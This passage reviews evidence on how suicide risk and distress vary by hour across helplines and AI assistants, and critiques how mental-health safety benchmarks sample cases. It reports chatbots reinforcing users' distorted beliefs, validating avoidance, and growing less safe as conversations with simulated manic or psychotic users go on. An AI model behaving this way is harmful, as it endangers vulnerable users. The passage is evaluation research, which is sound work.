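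Age explains part of that ratio. Women aged 30 or under made up 65% of callers after midnight but 46% during the day, and 1.2% of their calls were high-risk, compared with 0.3% for older women. If risk depended only on age group, about 0.9% of calls would be high-risk after midnight and 0.7% during the day. That difference is too small to explain the whole ratio, so night and daytime callers must also differ in some other way.

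Women who reported suicidal thoughts were a larger share of the hotline's callers during the day, while women with a suicide plan were a larger share after midnight. An evaluator who counted every sign of suicidal thinking would therefore find the daytime calls more worrying, but counting only plans would make the calls after midnight look worse.

High-risk calls per hour peaked in the evening, with 49 calls in five hours, compared with 41 in the seven hours after midnight and 31 in the twelve daytime hours.

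### What people talk about

Crisis Text Line's early data are the best-known evidence on how the topics people raise change over the day. Advisory Board's *What's the most anxious moment of our days?* summarised 2014 figures on about 70,000 people. Anxiety peaked at 8 a.m. and 3 p.m., depression at 8 and 9 p.m., substance abuse at 5 a.m. and 7 p.m., and suicidal thoughts at 6 a.m., noon and 8 p.m.

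The summary does not specify whether a topic peaks in the hour with the most conversations about it or in the hour when it makes up the largest share of conversations. The two measures could differ greatly at 6 a.m., when few people text. Three peaks spread across the day look more like noise than a daily rhythm. The anxiety peaks also don't match Popular Science's *How Crisis Text Line Is (Carefully) Sharing What Users Say*, which reports that anxiety in young people is highest between 7 and 9 p.m.

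Some of the pattern probably follows the school timetable. Government Executive (2014) reported that messages about bullying began at around 9 a.m., when students arrived at school. Crisis Text Line's *100 Things We Learned From Our First 100M Messages* says that the organisation receives the most overnight texts in July and August, when American schools are closed. These figures are too old and too loosely defined to determine which topics a safety test should cover at each hour.

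### Why contact records can mislead

A service can answer only as many people as its staff can handle. Suppose 60 people ring a helpline at 9 p.m. and another 60 at 3 a.m., but volunteers can answer only 50 in the evening and 20 at night. The number of answered calls would be 60% lower at 3 a.m. even though demand was the same.

Counting attempted calls, by contrast, can overstate demand. In *Predicting Caller Type From a Mental Health and Well-Being Helpline*, Grigorash, O'Neill and colleagues (2018) analysed Samaritans' Irish phone logs. The line had no queue, so callers either got through at once or heard an engaged tone, and many redialled. One person who tries six times adds six calls to the log, so a shortage of volunteers at night could make demand look larger than it is. AIHW's *Mental health*, an Australian government series, therefore reports attempted contacts, which represent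 demand, separately from those the services managed to answer. The gap can be large. Lifeline Australia answered 84.5% of its calls in 2019–20, and one call in five went unanswered in 2021, according to *Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation*.

Even the number of answered calls doesn't show how many people called, because a few people call very often. In the Irish logs, 40 callers rang about 11,000 times each over almost four years. Going by the averages in Grigorash and colleagues' paper, those 40 made nearly a third of the 1.39 million answered calls analysed, although the paper's text puts their share of the total volume at 20%. In the Lifeline Australia data used in Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues' *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (2016), 3% of callers made 60% of the calls. If a few such callers usually ring at 2 a.m., they can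 create a night-time peak by themselves.

A crisis line can receive more calls from fewer people. *Behavior of Callers to a Crisis Helpline* (Turkington, Mulvenna and colleagues, 2020) compared calls to Samaritans in the four weeks before Ireland's first confirmed case of COVID-19 with calls in four weeks of lockdown. Calls rose by 11% while the number of callers fell by 16%. Average call length also increased at almost every hour, including the early morning. The logs did not record how distressed callers were, so the researchers could not tell whether people felt worse or had fewer others to talk to.

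Privacy also affects when people seek help. A teenager whose parent sleeps in the next room may wait until the parent is asleep, so the conversation happens at 1 a.m. even if the distress began at dinner. According to an article about Crisis Text Line in the student magazine Her Campus, texting is safer for some people when nobody else is around. The same article mentions longer waits late at night, which could lead some people to give up before a counsellor replies.

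The recorded hour can also be wrong. Crisis Text Line uses texters' area codes to estimate their locations, according to its *United in Empathy* (2024). If someone keeps a New York number after moving to California, an analyst who relies on the area code will record their 10 p.m. message as sent at 1 a.m.

The records are weakest on people who never get in touch. *Temporal Patterns of Engagement and Sentiment in a Suicide Prevention Mobile App* (Gabarron, Massicot and Denecke, 2026) analysed three years of data from SERO, a Swiss app. Users can write a safety plan, a personal list of warning signs, coping strategies and sources of motivation for use in a crisis. They worked on these plans most at around 2 to 3 p.m. and least from midnight to 3 a.m.

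SERO users can also rate how close they feel to a crisis by placing a marker on an on-screen scale from 0 (close to crisis) to 25 (feeling safe). The average rating was 13.4 between 6 a.m. and 2 p.m., 12.6 between 2 and 10 p.m., and 11.3 at night, which Gabarron and colleagues defined as 10 p.m. to 5:59 a.m. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the night-time average was imprecise (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 13.2), so the result doesn't show that distress stays level. The comments that users wrote with their ratings were most negative at 11 p.m. and from 2 to 5 a.m. (the paper's abstract misprints these early hours as the afternoon). This pattern is only suggestive, because the comments were scored by a language model trained on tweets that nobody had validated on writing about suicide.

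Gabarron and colleagues warn against taking low use of a safety-planning app at night as a sign of low risk. Writing a safety plan takes concentration, and people in an acute crisis may not open the app at all.

One way around this problem is to look at everything people type, whether or not they contact a service. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* did this in two groups of young people. In both groups, an entry was most likely to contain suicide-related language between midnight and 6 a.m. About 12% of the suicide-related entries were in apps that people don't normally use to talk to others, such as web browsers and notes. The measure has its own flaws, since a word list can match a joke or a song lyric, and the participants were already at high risk. But unlike a helpline's log, the keyboard data include ordinary messages,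 so researchers can calculate what share of entries at a given hour are suicide-related.

### What applies to AI assistants

An assistant normally replies within seconds at any hour, so staffing and busy lines have little effect on its records. Typing is also quieter than a phone call. If some people turn to a chatbot because other services are closed, its traffic could rise in the hours when a helpline answers the fewest calls. The daily pattern of answered calls is therefore a poor guide to when people have acute-risk conversations with an assistant.

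Assistants also receive a much larger share of ordinary messages than crisis services do. About one in five krisenchat users showed suicidal ideation, whereas OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT's weekly users was 0.15%. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. The other conversations on a crisis service are mostly about other kinds of distress, which may rise and fall at similar times, while those on an assistant are mostly about work, school and everyday tasks.

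The overnight drop in those everyday conversations could matter more than any change in distress. Suppose acute-risk conversations between 3 and 6 a.m. fall to 38% of their early-evening level, as the suicidal-ideation calls did in Yorkshire. If all other use falls to 10%, the acute-risk share becomes almost four times as high as in the evening. If other use also falls to 38%, the share doesn't change. The steady shares in Yorkshire and on krisenchat are compatible with either outcome. The keyboard data are more comparable to assistant use because they include everyday typing, and they point towards a higher share at night, at least among adolescents already at risk.

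Two lessons carry over more easily. The Hangzhou calls show why evaluators should record suicidal thoughts and suicide plans separately before comparing hours. Evaluators also should not compare a share of users at one hour with a share of messages at another, because krisenchat users with suicidal ideation averaged 6.0 sessions, compared with 3.2 for other users, and sent more messages per session.

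## What people ask AI assistants at night

Conversations with AI assistants seem to become more personal at night. Microsoft and Anthropic have both found signs of this in their own data, and university researchers have found that people with more symptoms of depression have a larger share of their ChatGPT conversations late at night. But nobody has published the share of conversations at each hour that involve acute risk, which is the figure an evaluator would need most.

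### Topics that rise at night

The largest study is *It's About Time* (2025), in which Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft analysed 37.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Copilot, from January to September 2025. They excluded business and school accounts. Software labelled each conversation with one of 30 topics, and the researchers ranked the topics by how common they were in each hour. Religion and philosophy rose in the ranking during the night and stayed high until dawn. On phones, health and fitness ranked first at every hour.

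A topic can move up a ranking while its share of conversations stays the same. Suppose religion and philosophy makes up 3% of conversations at noon, behind programming at 4% and education at 3.5%. If programming and education both fall to 2% at night and entertainment takes up the difference, religion and philosophy moves up two places while staying at 3%. Health could also go from 12% of phone conversations at noon to 25% at 3 a.m. and rank first both times. The Copilot rankings therefore can't be used to estimate how common any kind of conversation is.

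The topics are also too broad to identify people in distress. Mental health shares a category with self-improvement and self-help, and that category made the desktop top ten in June but not in July. A message about wanting to die could be classified there, under health or relationships, or under philosophy if the user asks whether life has any point.

In June 2026 Anthropic published hourly data on Claude in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the assistant. Requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m. local time. Anthropic compared how often each topic came up in a given hour with that topic's own average. Recipes, for example, were 2.3 times as frequent as average at 6 p.m.

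These are shares of each hour's conversations, so they show when a topic becomes relatively more common overnight, even though total traffic drops. But the number of people asking may still be small. If sleep advice made up 0.6% of conversations at 5 a.m. and 0.2% on average, but traffic at that hour was a fifth of the average, Claude would receive 40% fewer requests for sleep advice then than in an average hour. Asking how to fall asleep is also hardly an emergency, although poor sleep has predicted suicidal thoughts the next day in some patients.

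Anthropic found that emotional support was among the topics that grew at weekends, when personal use rose from about 35% of conversations to just under 50%. Much of that growth could come from the drop in work use, since emotional support's share of all conversations would rise by about 40% even if it stayed a constant fraction of personal use. The finding suggests that a sample of weekday conversations would contain too little emotional support. Anthropic reported the change by day of the week and not by hour, so the data don't show whether people ask for more support at night.

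Anthropic's data also suggest that different people are online at different times. When people used Claude for work at night or at weekends, their tasks were more often typical of highly paid occupations, such as marketing management or programming. In a panel of about 300,000 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, the marketing company Profound found that users under 29 were active latest in the day and that use by people over 65 dropped off early in the evening. Work conversations were least common overnight and peaked at around 11 a.m., while other conversations varied less.

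Profound's panel is not a random sample of users, and it has no data on distress. Still, both patterns could raise the proportion of night-time use that involves acute risk, because people use assistants less for work at night and, in American death records, the night-time excess in suicide is greatest among the young.

### Emotional wellbeing on Copilot

In a later Microsoft study, *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) used software to sort more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 by what the user wanted. The category closest to distress, emotional wellbeing, made up 3.9% of the conversations. It covers coping strategies, stress management and behavioural health.

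In *Health Check*, an article about the same research, Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah report that emotional wellbeing made up 3.4% of health conversations in the morning and daytime, 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% at night, about one and a half times the daytime share. The article doesn't specify which hours count as night. These figures are the closest public evidence on how distress in conversations with an assistant changes over the day.

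Part of the increase probably comes from a change of device. People mostly use Copilot on computers by day and on phones at night, and emotional wellbeing conversations are 75% more common on phones. If phones went from 40% of health conversations by day to 80% at night, and the share about emotional wellbeing on each device stayed the same, the overall share would rise by 23%. For the change of device to explain the whole increase, phones would have to account for less than 20% of conversations by day and nearly all of them at night. That seems too extreme, so people on the same device probably also raise these subjects more often at night.

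Most of these conversations are nowhere near a crisis. The largest group in the emotional wellbeing category, at 31%, was people trying to understand their own emotional or behavioural problems. Another 12% was support for a current emotional difficulty, and 12% was about helping a child, friend or relative. The percentages by time of day are shares of health conversations only. If health takes up more of Copilot's traffic at night, emotional wellbeing rises faster as a share of all conversations than these figures suggest, and if health takes up less, it rises more slowly.

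Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out that negative mood tends to rise in the evening, when people may also have more time to reflect and fewer professionals to turn to. Their data can't separate these explanations. January may be an unusual month for health questions because of New Year's resolutions.

### Depression and night-time use of ChatGPT

Company data show what people write about, but usually not how those people are doing. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) covers both. Its participants were 766 ChatGPT users in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They donated their ChatGPT histories, which contained 187,093 conversations, and completed the PHQ-8, an eight-item questionnaire about symptoms of depression in the past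 two weeks. Scores range from 0 to 24, and 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms.

Sehgal and colleagues defined night as 23:00 to 04:59, the same hours that Tubbs and colleagues used for American suicides.

| | PHQ-8 score below 10 | PHQ-8 score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 571 | 195 |
| Conversations | 140,603 | 46,490 |
| Share of conversations at night | 9.7% | 14.2% |
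| Share about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Share involving loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Responses recommending a professional (health and mental-health conversations only) | 16.0% | 16.9% |

Night covers a quarter of the day but accounted for less than a quarter of each group's ChatGPT conversations. Adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, time zone and total use left a difference of 4.6 percentage points between the groups, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 6.7. The difference was similar in the 14 days before the survey, the period the questionnaire covers, when people with higher scores had 14.5% of their conversations at night, compared with 9.4% for the others.

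The PHQ-8 questionnaire itself may explain some of the difference. One of its eight questions is about trouble sleeping or sleeping too much, and another is about tiredness. Someone with insomnia is therefore likely both to score higher and to be awake at 2 a.m., even if their mood is fairly good. Sehgal and colleagues list insomnia, anxious rumination, loneliness, caring for someone and shift work among the possible reasons for night-time use, but their data can't distinguish between them. The PHQ-8 omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts, so a high score doesn't measure suicide risk.

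The percentages are averages over people, so someone with 2 of 10 conversations at night counts as much as someone with 200 of 1,000. This is the right method for comparing two groups of people, but estimating prevalence requires the share of conversations, which heavy users can dominate. If the averages also held for conversations, people with higher scores would account for about a third of the sample's night-time conversations and about a quarter of its other conversations, so the hour would be only weak evidence about any one user.

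The night-time figures also cover conversations on every subject. A person with severe depression who asks for a pasta recipe at midnight counts towards the 14.2%. People with higher scores talked about mental health more often overall, but Sehgal and colleagues don't report whether those people did so more at night.

The same data could partly answer that question. Sehgal and colleagues had a language model label every conversation for content about death or self-harm, separating grief from passive and active self-harm. They also had the local time of each conversation, but the paper doesn't combine the labels with the times.

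Even if it did, the result would be imprecise. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 were acute-risk at every hour. Of the roughly 20,000 night-time conversations, about 20 would then be acute-risk. With so few cases, the true night-time rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5 per 1,000. The uncertainty would be greater if a few people had most of these conversations. The labels could also be wrong, since the researchers describe them as exploratory and didn't validate them.

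The last row of the table shows how often ChatGPT recommended a professional. The rates were similar for people with higher and lower scores, which Sehgal and colleagues call a potential gap because people with higher scores disclosed more and asked for support more often. After adjustment for the topic, the model and other factors, ChatGPT recommended a professional 2.6 percentage points more often to people with higher scores, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

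It's hard to tell from this whether ChatGPT recommended professionals too rarely. Many health conversations, such as questions about diet, don't need a referral, and nobody checked which ones did. ChatGPT also didn't know anyone's score. When the researchers trained models to identify high scorers from the language in their histories, the best model ranked a random high scorer above a random lower scorer only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper doesn't split recommendations by hour, so it also can't show whether ChatGPT responds differently at night.

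People in an acute crisis are probably rare in this sample, because participants had to be regular ChatGPT users willing to complete a survey and share their chat history. Many histories cover a year or more, so the responses come from several models, some of which OpenAI has since replaced.

### Whether people write because services are closed

Tolmachev and colleagues suggest that people turn to Copilot at night when they can't easily reach a clinician, a pharmacist or their friends and family. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

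OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT in the United States happen outside clinic hours (8 a.m. to 5 p.m. local time). But 15 of every 24 hours, or 62.5%, are outside clinic hours, so an even spread of conversations would give a similar figure. If OpenAI also counted weekends as closed, an even spread would put 73% of conversations outside clinic hours, more than it found. The figure also includes conversations at 7 p.m. as well as 3 a.m., so it doesn't show how much people use ChatGPT at night.

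In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 American adults, who wrote about why they had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. They also interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. Despite the title, the survey asked how long ago the crisis had happened but not at what time of day, and the paper doesn't report how many happened at night.

None of the respondents quoted in the paper gives a clock time. One implies it was night by describing the chatbot as a bridge until they could call their therapist in the morning. The paper's remark that crises don't only happen during office hours "of 9-5" comes from a clinician, not from someone describing their own crisis.

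Ajmani and colleagues also cite Tubbs and colleagues' 2024 analysis as evidence that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m. That analysis covered deaths, not attempts, and the raw count was highest at noon.

Of the respondents, 32% said they had no professional or peer available at the time. Some may have been seeking help outside office hours, but others may have been unable to afford a therapist at any hour. A third of all respondents had a household income below $30,000. Other common reasons for using a chatbot were fear of being judged (33%) and fear of being a burden (26%), which could apply at any time of day.

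None of the respondents reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. The American 988 line is open all night, so closed services can't fully explain this. One person found the repeated referrals frustrating and went to sleep.

These accounts help explain why people choose a chatbot over another person, but not how common that choice is, because everyone in the survey had already made it. Of the respondents, 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described. Only four said they had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal.

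### Abusive messages and the "dawn" peak

*Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues* (2025) suggests that users send harmful messages to chatbots most often at "dawn", which it defines as midnight to 6 a.m. The study analysed about 611,000 English messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that others have used as test material, and 8.8 million messages from SimSimi, a casual chat app. It counted a message as harmful if it scored 0.7 or more on Perspective, a Google tool that rates how abusive a text seems on a scale from 0 to 1.

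The table shows the published figure for each period, and the same figure divided by the number of hours.

| Period | Hours | SimSimi | SimSimi, per hour | WildChat | WildChat, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn (00:00–06:00) | 6 | 2.61% | 0.44% | 0.45% | 0.075% |
| Morning (06:00–09:00) | 3 | 0.87% | 0.29% | 0.14% | 0.047% |
| Daytime (09:00–16:00) | 7 | 1.22% | 0.17% | 0.35% | 0.050% |
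| Evening (16:00–21:00) | 5 | 1.70% | 0.34% | 0.27% | 0.054% |
| Night (21:00–24:00) | 3 | 1.32% | 0.44% | 0.18% | 0.060% |
| Whole day | 24 | 7.72% | | 1.39% | |

The researchers seem to have divided the harmful messages in each period by all the messages in the day, not by all the messages in that period as described in the paper's methods section. A period could therefore have a high figure just because people send a lot of messages in it. In both datasets, the figures for the five periods add up exactly to the figure for the whole day. If the researchers had followed the described method, the whole-day figure would be a weighted average of the five and fall between the lowest and the highest. For SimSimi it is 7.72%, almost three times the highest.

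The dawn period accounts for 34% of SimSimi's harmful messages. If it also accounts for 34% of all messages, people are no more abusive then than during the rest of the day. If it accounts for 20% of all messages, 13% of dawn messages are harmful, which is well above average. If it accounts for 40%, the rate is 6.5%, which is below average. The paper's conclusion could still be right, since these totals would imply a high rate of abuse if the service had little overnight traffic. WildChat is public, so anyone could check by counting its messages in each period.

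The dawn period is twice as long as morning or night. Per hour, SimSimi's figures for night and dawn are almost identical, though dawn still ranks first in WildChat.

Time zones could also shift the peak. The researchers worked out local time from the user's country, but the United States has several time zones. If they used Eastern time for the whole country, they would have counted a message sent from California at 9:30 p.m. as a dawn message, moving part of the West Coast's busy evening into the dawn period.

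The totals also count some messages more than once, such as those Perspective scores as both toxic and profane. The real share of harmful messages on SimSimi is therefore between 4.02%, the share for toxicity alone, and 7.72%.

Even correct hourly rates of abuse would be of little use for studying acute risk. Perspective measures whether a message is likely to drive people out of a conversation, so it can give a high score to someone who swears at a chatbot for fun and a low one to someone who calmly writes that their family would be better off without them. An earlier analysis of SimSimi found that roughly 48% of its harmful messages were about sex. The paper recommends making filters somewhat stricter at dawn and in the evening, but its figures don't establish that users are more abusive at those times, let alone more distressed.

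### The missing hourly figure

No public dataset or company report gives the share of acute-risk conversations by local hour for any assistant, though the companies probably have enough conversations to calculate it. Microsoft sampled 37.5 million Copilot conversations. If 1% of them took place between 3 and 4 a.m., that hour would contain 375,000 conversations. About 190 of those would be acute-risk if the rate were one in 2,000, in line with OpenAI's estimate for suicidal thinking in ChatGPT messages. That would be enough to estimate the share to within about 14% either way, if the software used to detect acute risk made no mistakes. Because of false alarms, a company would also have to check the software's accuracy separately at different hours.

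Until a company does this, the increase in emotional wellbeing conversations on Copilot is the best basis for a rough guess. If acute-risk conversations increased by the same proportion, a daytime share of one in 2,000 would become about one in 1,300 at night. The real increase could be much larger or smaller, because everyday stress and acute risk may follow different patterns, as suicidal thoughts and suicide plans did on the Hangzhou hotline.

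## What mental-health safety benchmarks sample

A benchmark is a standard test that evaluators run on several models to compare them. Designers of mental-health benchmarks choose their cases by diagnosis, suicide risk, type of hazard or difficulty. The published descriptions of five prominent benchmarks don't mention selecting cases or reporting scores by hour of day. Some of these benchmarks include circumstances that often go with late hours, such as exhaustion or loneliness, and a model can respond to those without knowing the time.

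### SIM-VAIL's simulated users

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, the most detailed of the five, in which one language model plays a vulnerable user and a chatbot replies. Its 30 user profiles pair five psychiatric vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment) with six intents. An intent is what the user wants from the conversation, such as agreement with a belief, permission for a risky action, or a chatbot to depend on. In one profile, a depressed user who has been cancelling plans and skipping therapy wants to hear that avoiding people is wise.

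Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in three separate conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation had at most ten turns, with one user message and one reply per turn. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored every turn and every whole conversation from 1 to 10. The analysis used 13 measures that three psychiatrists had selected as relevant to mental-health risk, such as reinforcing a distorted belief or failing to respond to suicidal thoughts. Scoring 6,367 turns and 810 conversations on these measures produced about 93,000 ratings.

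The chatbots' replies were least safe for users with psychosis or mania and safest for users with OCD, but the user's intent could change this. Users with OCD usually got fairly safe replies unless they wanted to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score and Grok 4 the worst. All nine models are more than a year old, so the scores may not apply to current models.

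Concerning behaviour also increased as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. Part of this increase may come from the method. The model playing the user could end a conversation early, for instance after the chatbot broke a rule, and the researchers then carried the last score forward to turn ten. A reviewer quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* pointed out that this would hide any later recovery, but was satisfied with the revised version, which also included a more direct test. According to the University of Oxford, when the researchers replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation, the later exchanges became safer. This is better evidence that the chatbot's own replies drive some of the increase.

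None of the 30 profiles in the preprint specifies a time, date or place. Three of the six mania profiles mention going without sleep, but these users feel exceptional and see no need for rest. No profile describes someone who wants to sleep and can't, like the student with insomnia in the Mind after Midnight review. One depression profile mentions exhaustion, and another has a user who feels very alone. None mentions alcohol or services being closed.

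The model playing the user had instructions to invent a realistic personal background, so its messages may mention the hour unprompted. The researchers have published the conversations in an online explorer, where anyone could look for such mentions.

### Quotas, clinicians and difficult cases

Other designers choose their cases differently. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, built mainly at the mental-health company Spring Health. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a general hazard test from the industry association MLCommons. OpenAI has a broad health test called HealthBench and separate tests for sensitive conversations.

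| Test | Who wrote the users' messages | Size | Format | Whom or what it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | A language model, from researchers' profiles | 810 conversations | Up to 10 turns | People with one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities |
| VERA-MH | A language model, from invented users that clinicians checked | 100 invented users, two conversations each | Up to 30 turns | Mostly Americans, 90% of them with some suicide risk |
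| HealthBench | Mostly language models, with physicians' guidance | 5,000 conversations | Multi-turn | Patients and health professionals in many countries |
| AILuminate | Three contractors | 12,000 official prompts and 12,000 for practice | Single-turn | Malicious or vulnerable users seeking a harmful answer |
| OpenAI's suicide and self-harm test | OpenAI, with clinicians' help | More than 1,000 conversations | Length not specified | Conversations likely to make a model fail |

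For VERA-MH, clinicians set 30 of the invented users at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. This split gives evaluators enough cases at every level, but it is not based on how common each level is among real users. A second model grades the conversations by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and guided the user to human care.

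Belli and colleagues list age, financial stress, access to mental-health care, social isolation and recent triggers among the characteristics of their invented users, but not the hour of day. The first version of the test had only ten invented users, none under 18. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared that version's automatic grades with clinicians' judgements, and warns that nobody yet knows whether the results carry over to real conversations.

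HealthBench covers health in general, from medical emergencies to questions that lack important details. According to *Medmarks* (2026), HealthBench's designers filtered the conversations for relevance, realism and consistency, and physicians then wrote grading criteria for each one. The designers also made a separate test from 1,000 especially difficult conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that they involved 262 physicians across 60 countries, and that models' worst-case scores were about a third lower than their averages. An average score can therefore hide the conversations where a mistake would do most harm, even when a test has good geographical coverage.

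The contractors for AILuminate had a quota of 1,000 official prompts for each of 12 hazards, ranging from violent crime to defamation. Suicide and self-harm therefore make up 8.3% of the test, far more than the share of ChatGPT messages with signs of suicidal thinking. Half of the prompts come from "naive" users who ask for something harmful directly, and half from "knowledgeable" users who offer an excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Someone who only hints at being in danger fits neither description well. The contractors recorded each prompt's user type, original language and source, and whether a language model helped write it, but MLCommons did not require them to record a time.

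In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult suicide and self-harm test cases, compared with 77% for the August version. The failure rate therefore fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%. OpenAI also estimated how much failures had fallen in live traffic, which allows a comparison with the test result.

| Topic | Failure rate on the hard test | Drop on the hard test | Estimated drop in live traffic |
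|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The hard tests and live traffic both showed improvement on all three topics, but the tests showed a larger improvement on two of them. This could be because OpenAI drew those two tests from known weak spots, where there was more to fix than usual. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI gave no margins of error and its live estimates depend on software that detects the relevant conversations. OpenAI also reported the live results only as percentage drops, so outsiders cannot work out how often ChatGPT still fails.

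OpenAI described its test conversations for the later GPT-5.1 model as representative of challenging examples from real use. The original examples must have had timestamps, but OpenAI did not break down the scores by hour.

### Grading a response for a particular user

Graders can also judge a response without knowing the user's circumstances. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) examined whether the same advice is equally safe for everyone. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered everyday questions about health and money, such as how to deal with feeling isolated and anxious. OpenAI's o3 graded each response from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without any information about the user and once with a user profile.

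For highly vulnerable users, the average score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the grader was given the user's profile. Up to half of that drop could come from the grader's instructions rather than the advice. The instructions allowed the grader to go one point below the score under its rules for highly vulnerable users, and one point above it for users with strong resources. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the scores against human experts, though they found the same pattern for all three models and both subjects.

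In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question itself. The score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but even with five facts it was still about a point below the score from a grader who knew nothing about them. Outside the experiment, users would have to volunteer these facts.

The profiles had 14 kinds of information, including income, family situation, social network and health, but not the hour. Advice to phone the family doctor straight away may be good at 2 p.m. but useless at 3 a.m., when the surgery is closed. The VERA-MH grader receives only the conversation, so it could not take this into account unless the user mentioned the time. An evaluator could use the same method for the hour as for the profiles, keeping the response fixed and telling the grader which services are open.

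Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that even a complete transcript is not enough. Two people can write similar words in very different mental states, and harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin and colleagues recommend following users after a conversation, including how they sleep that night. Their article is a proposal and does not test these measurements, but it identifies a harm that the five tests would miss. A chatbot could give kind and accurate replies throughout a conversation that keeps someone up until 4 a.m. Graders who read only the text would have no reason to mark it down, but the message times would show the problem.

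### Whether the tests misrepresent real use

The mix of cases in these tests is unlike an assistant's traffic at any hour. In VERA-MH, for example, 30% of users are at high risk of suicide. A reviewer of SIM-VAIL also noted that testers reach the models through an API, while the consumer apps may remember earlier chats and behave differently. An evaluator who presents scores from such tests as a picture of ordinary use misrepresents that use.

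Making each message more realistic would not solve this. In the journal version of SIM-VAIL, 27 clinicians rated the realism of simulated users' messages at an average of 4.14 out of 5, which shows that the messages are believable individually. A test made up entirely of believable messages from 3 a.m. could get the same rating as a test with no messages from that hour.

The designers reply that they never set out to represent ordinary use. The University of Oxford describes SIM-VAIL as a deliberate stress test and warns against reading the results as estimates of how often concerning interactions happen. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own tests. This is a good answer as long as researchers describe their results accordingly, but they do not always do so. The SIM-VAIL preprint calls mental-health risk "common" and treats the results as evidence about "current human-chatbot interactions".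 Tests with simulated users instructed to provoke failures cannot establish how common the risk is among real users.

*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, a study of platforms where people chat with AI characters, has the same problem. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) put 5,000 questions to characters on 16 platforms and judged 65.1% of the answers unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ordinary models. They chose the questions because they were more challenging than others in an existing benchmark, yet described their approach as close to how common users behave. They also asked the characters each question twice and graded both answers together, which gave a character two chances to fail. The large gap is good evidence that these platforms handle such questions worse than ordinary models do, but not that two-thirds of the replies people receive there are unsafe.

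Given this objection, a benchmark score cannot be treated as a rate of harm in real use, but a benchmark can still be used to find faults. If a chatbot encourages a simulated user with mania to stop sleeping, its developer has a reason to fix the model however rare such users are.

The mix of conversations in a test can change which of two models ranks higher only if each model fails less often in some kinds of conversation. The mix can also change the size of the gap between them, even when the ranking stays the same. In SIM-VAIL, the Grok models were close to the others with users who had OCD but far worse with users who had mania, so the size of their disadvantage depends on how many users of each kind the test includes.

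In other cases the ranking itself can change. Suppose model A fails in 2% of acute-risk conversations with sober users and 20% of those with drunk users, while model B fails in 5% and 10%. If drunk users made up 20% of acute-risk conversations in the afternoon and 46% at night, matching the shares with high blood alcohol in the American suicide records, the failure rates would be:

| | Model A | Model B |
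|---|---|---|
| Afternoon (20% drunk) | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Night (46% drunk) | 10.3% | 7.3% |

Model A would be slightly safer in the afternoon, and model B would be clearly safer at night. An evaluator with enough test cases involving drunk users could discover each model's weakness without knowing the hour. The hour would matter for deciding how much weight to give those cases.

The objection is also strong when a developer uses a high score to argue that a model is safe to release. Calling the benchmark a stress test does not answer the objection, because a good stress test must include the situations in which the model is likely to fail. A perfect score provides little reassurance about users who have been drinking if the benchmark did not simulate any.

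### The missing hour and the missing circumstances

Labeling an existing test case "3 a.m." in a spreadsheet doesn't change the text the model receives, whereas rewriting the case so that the user has been awake for 20 hours and has been drinking gives the model new information. Designers could therefore fill much of the gap in night-time coverage by adding such details, without knowing when these conversations usually happen.

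The tests already cover isolation reasonably well. VERA-MH includes it as a characteristic, several SIM-VAIL users rely on the chatbot in place of other people, and the profiles in *Safe for Whom?* describe the user's social network. The tests cover exhaustion much less. VERA-MH includes access to mental-health care, but that is a lasting circumstance, unlike having a therapist who cannot answer until morning.

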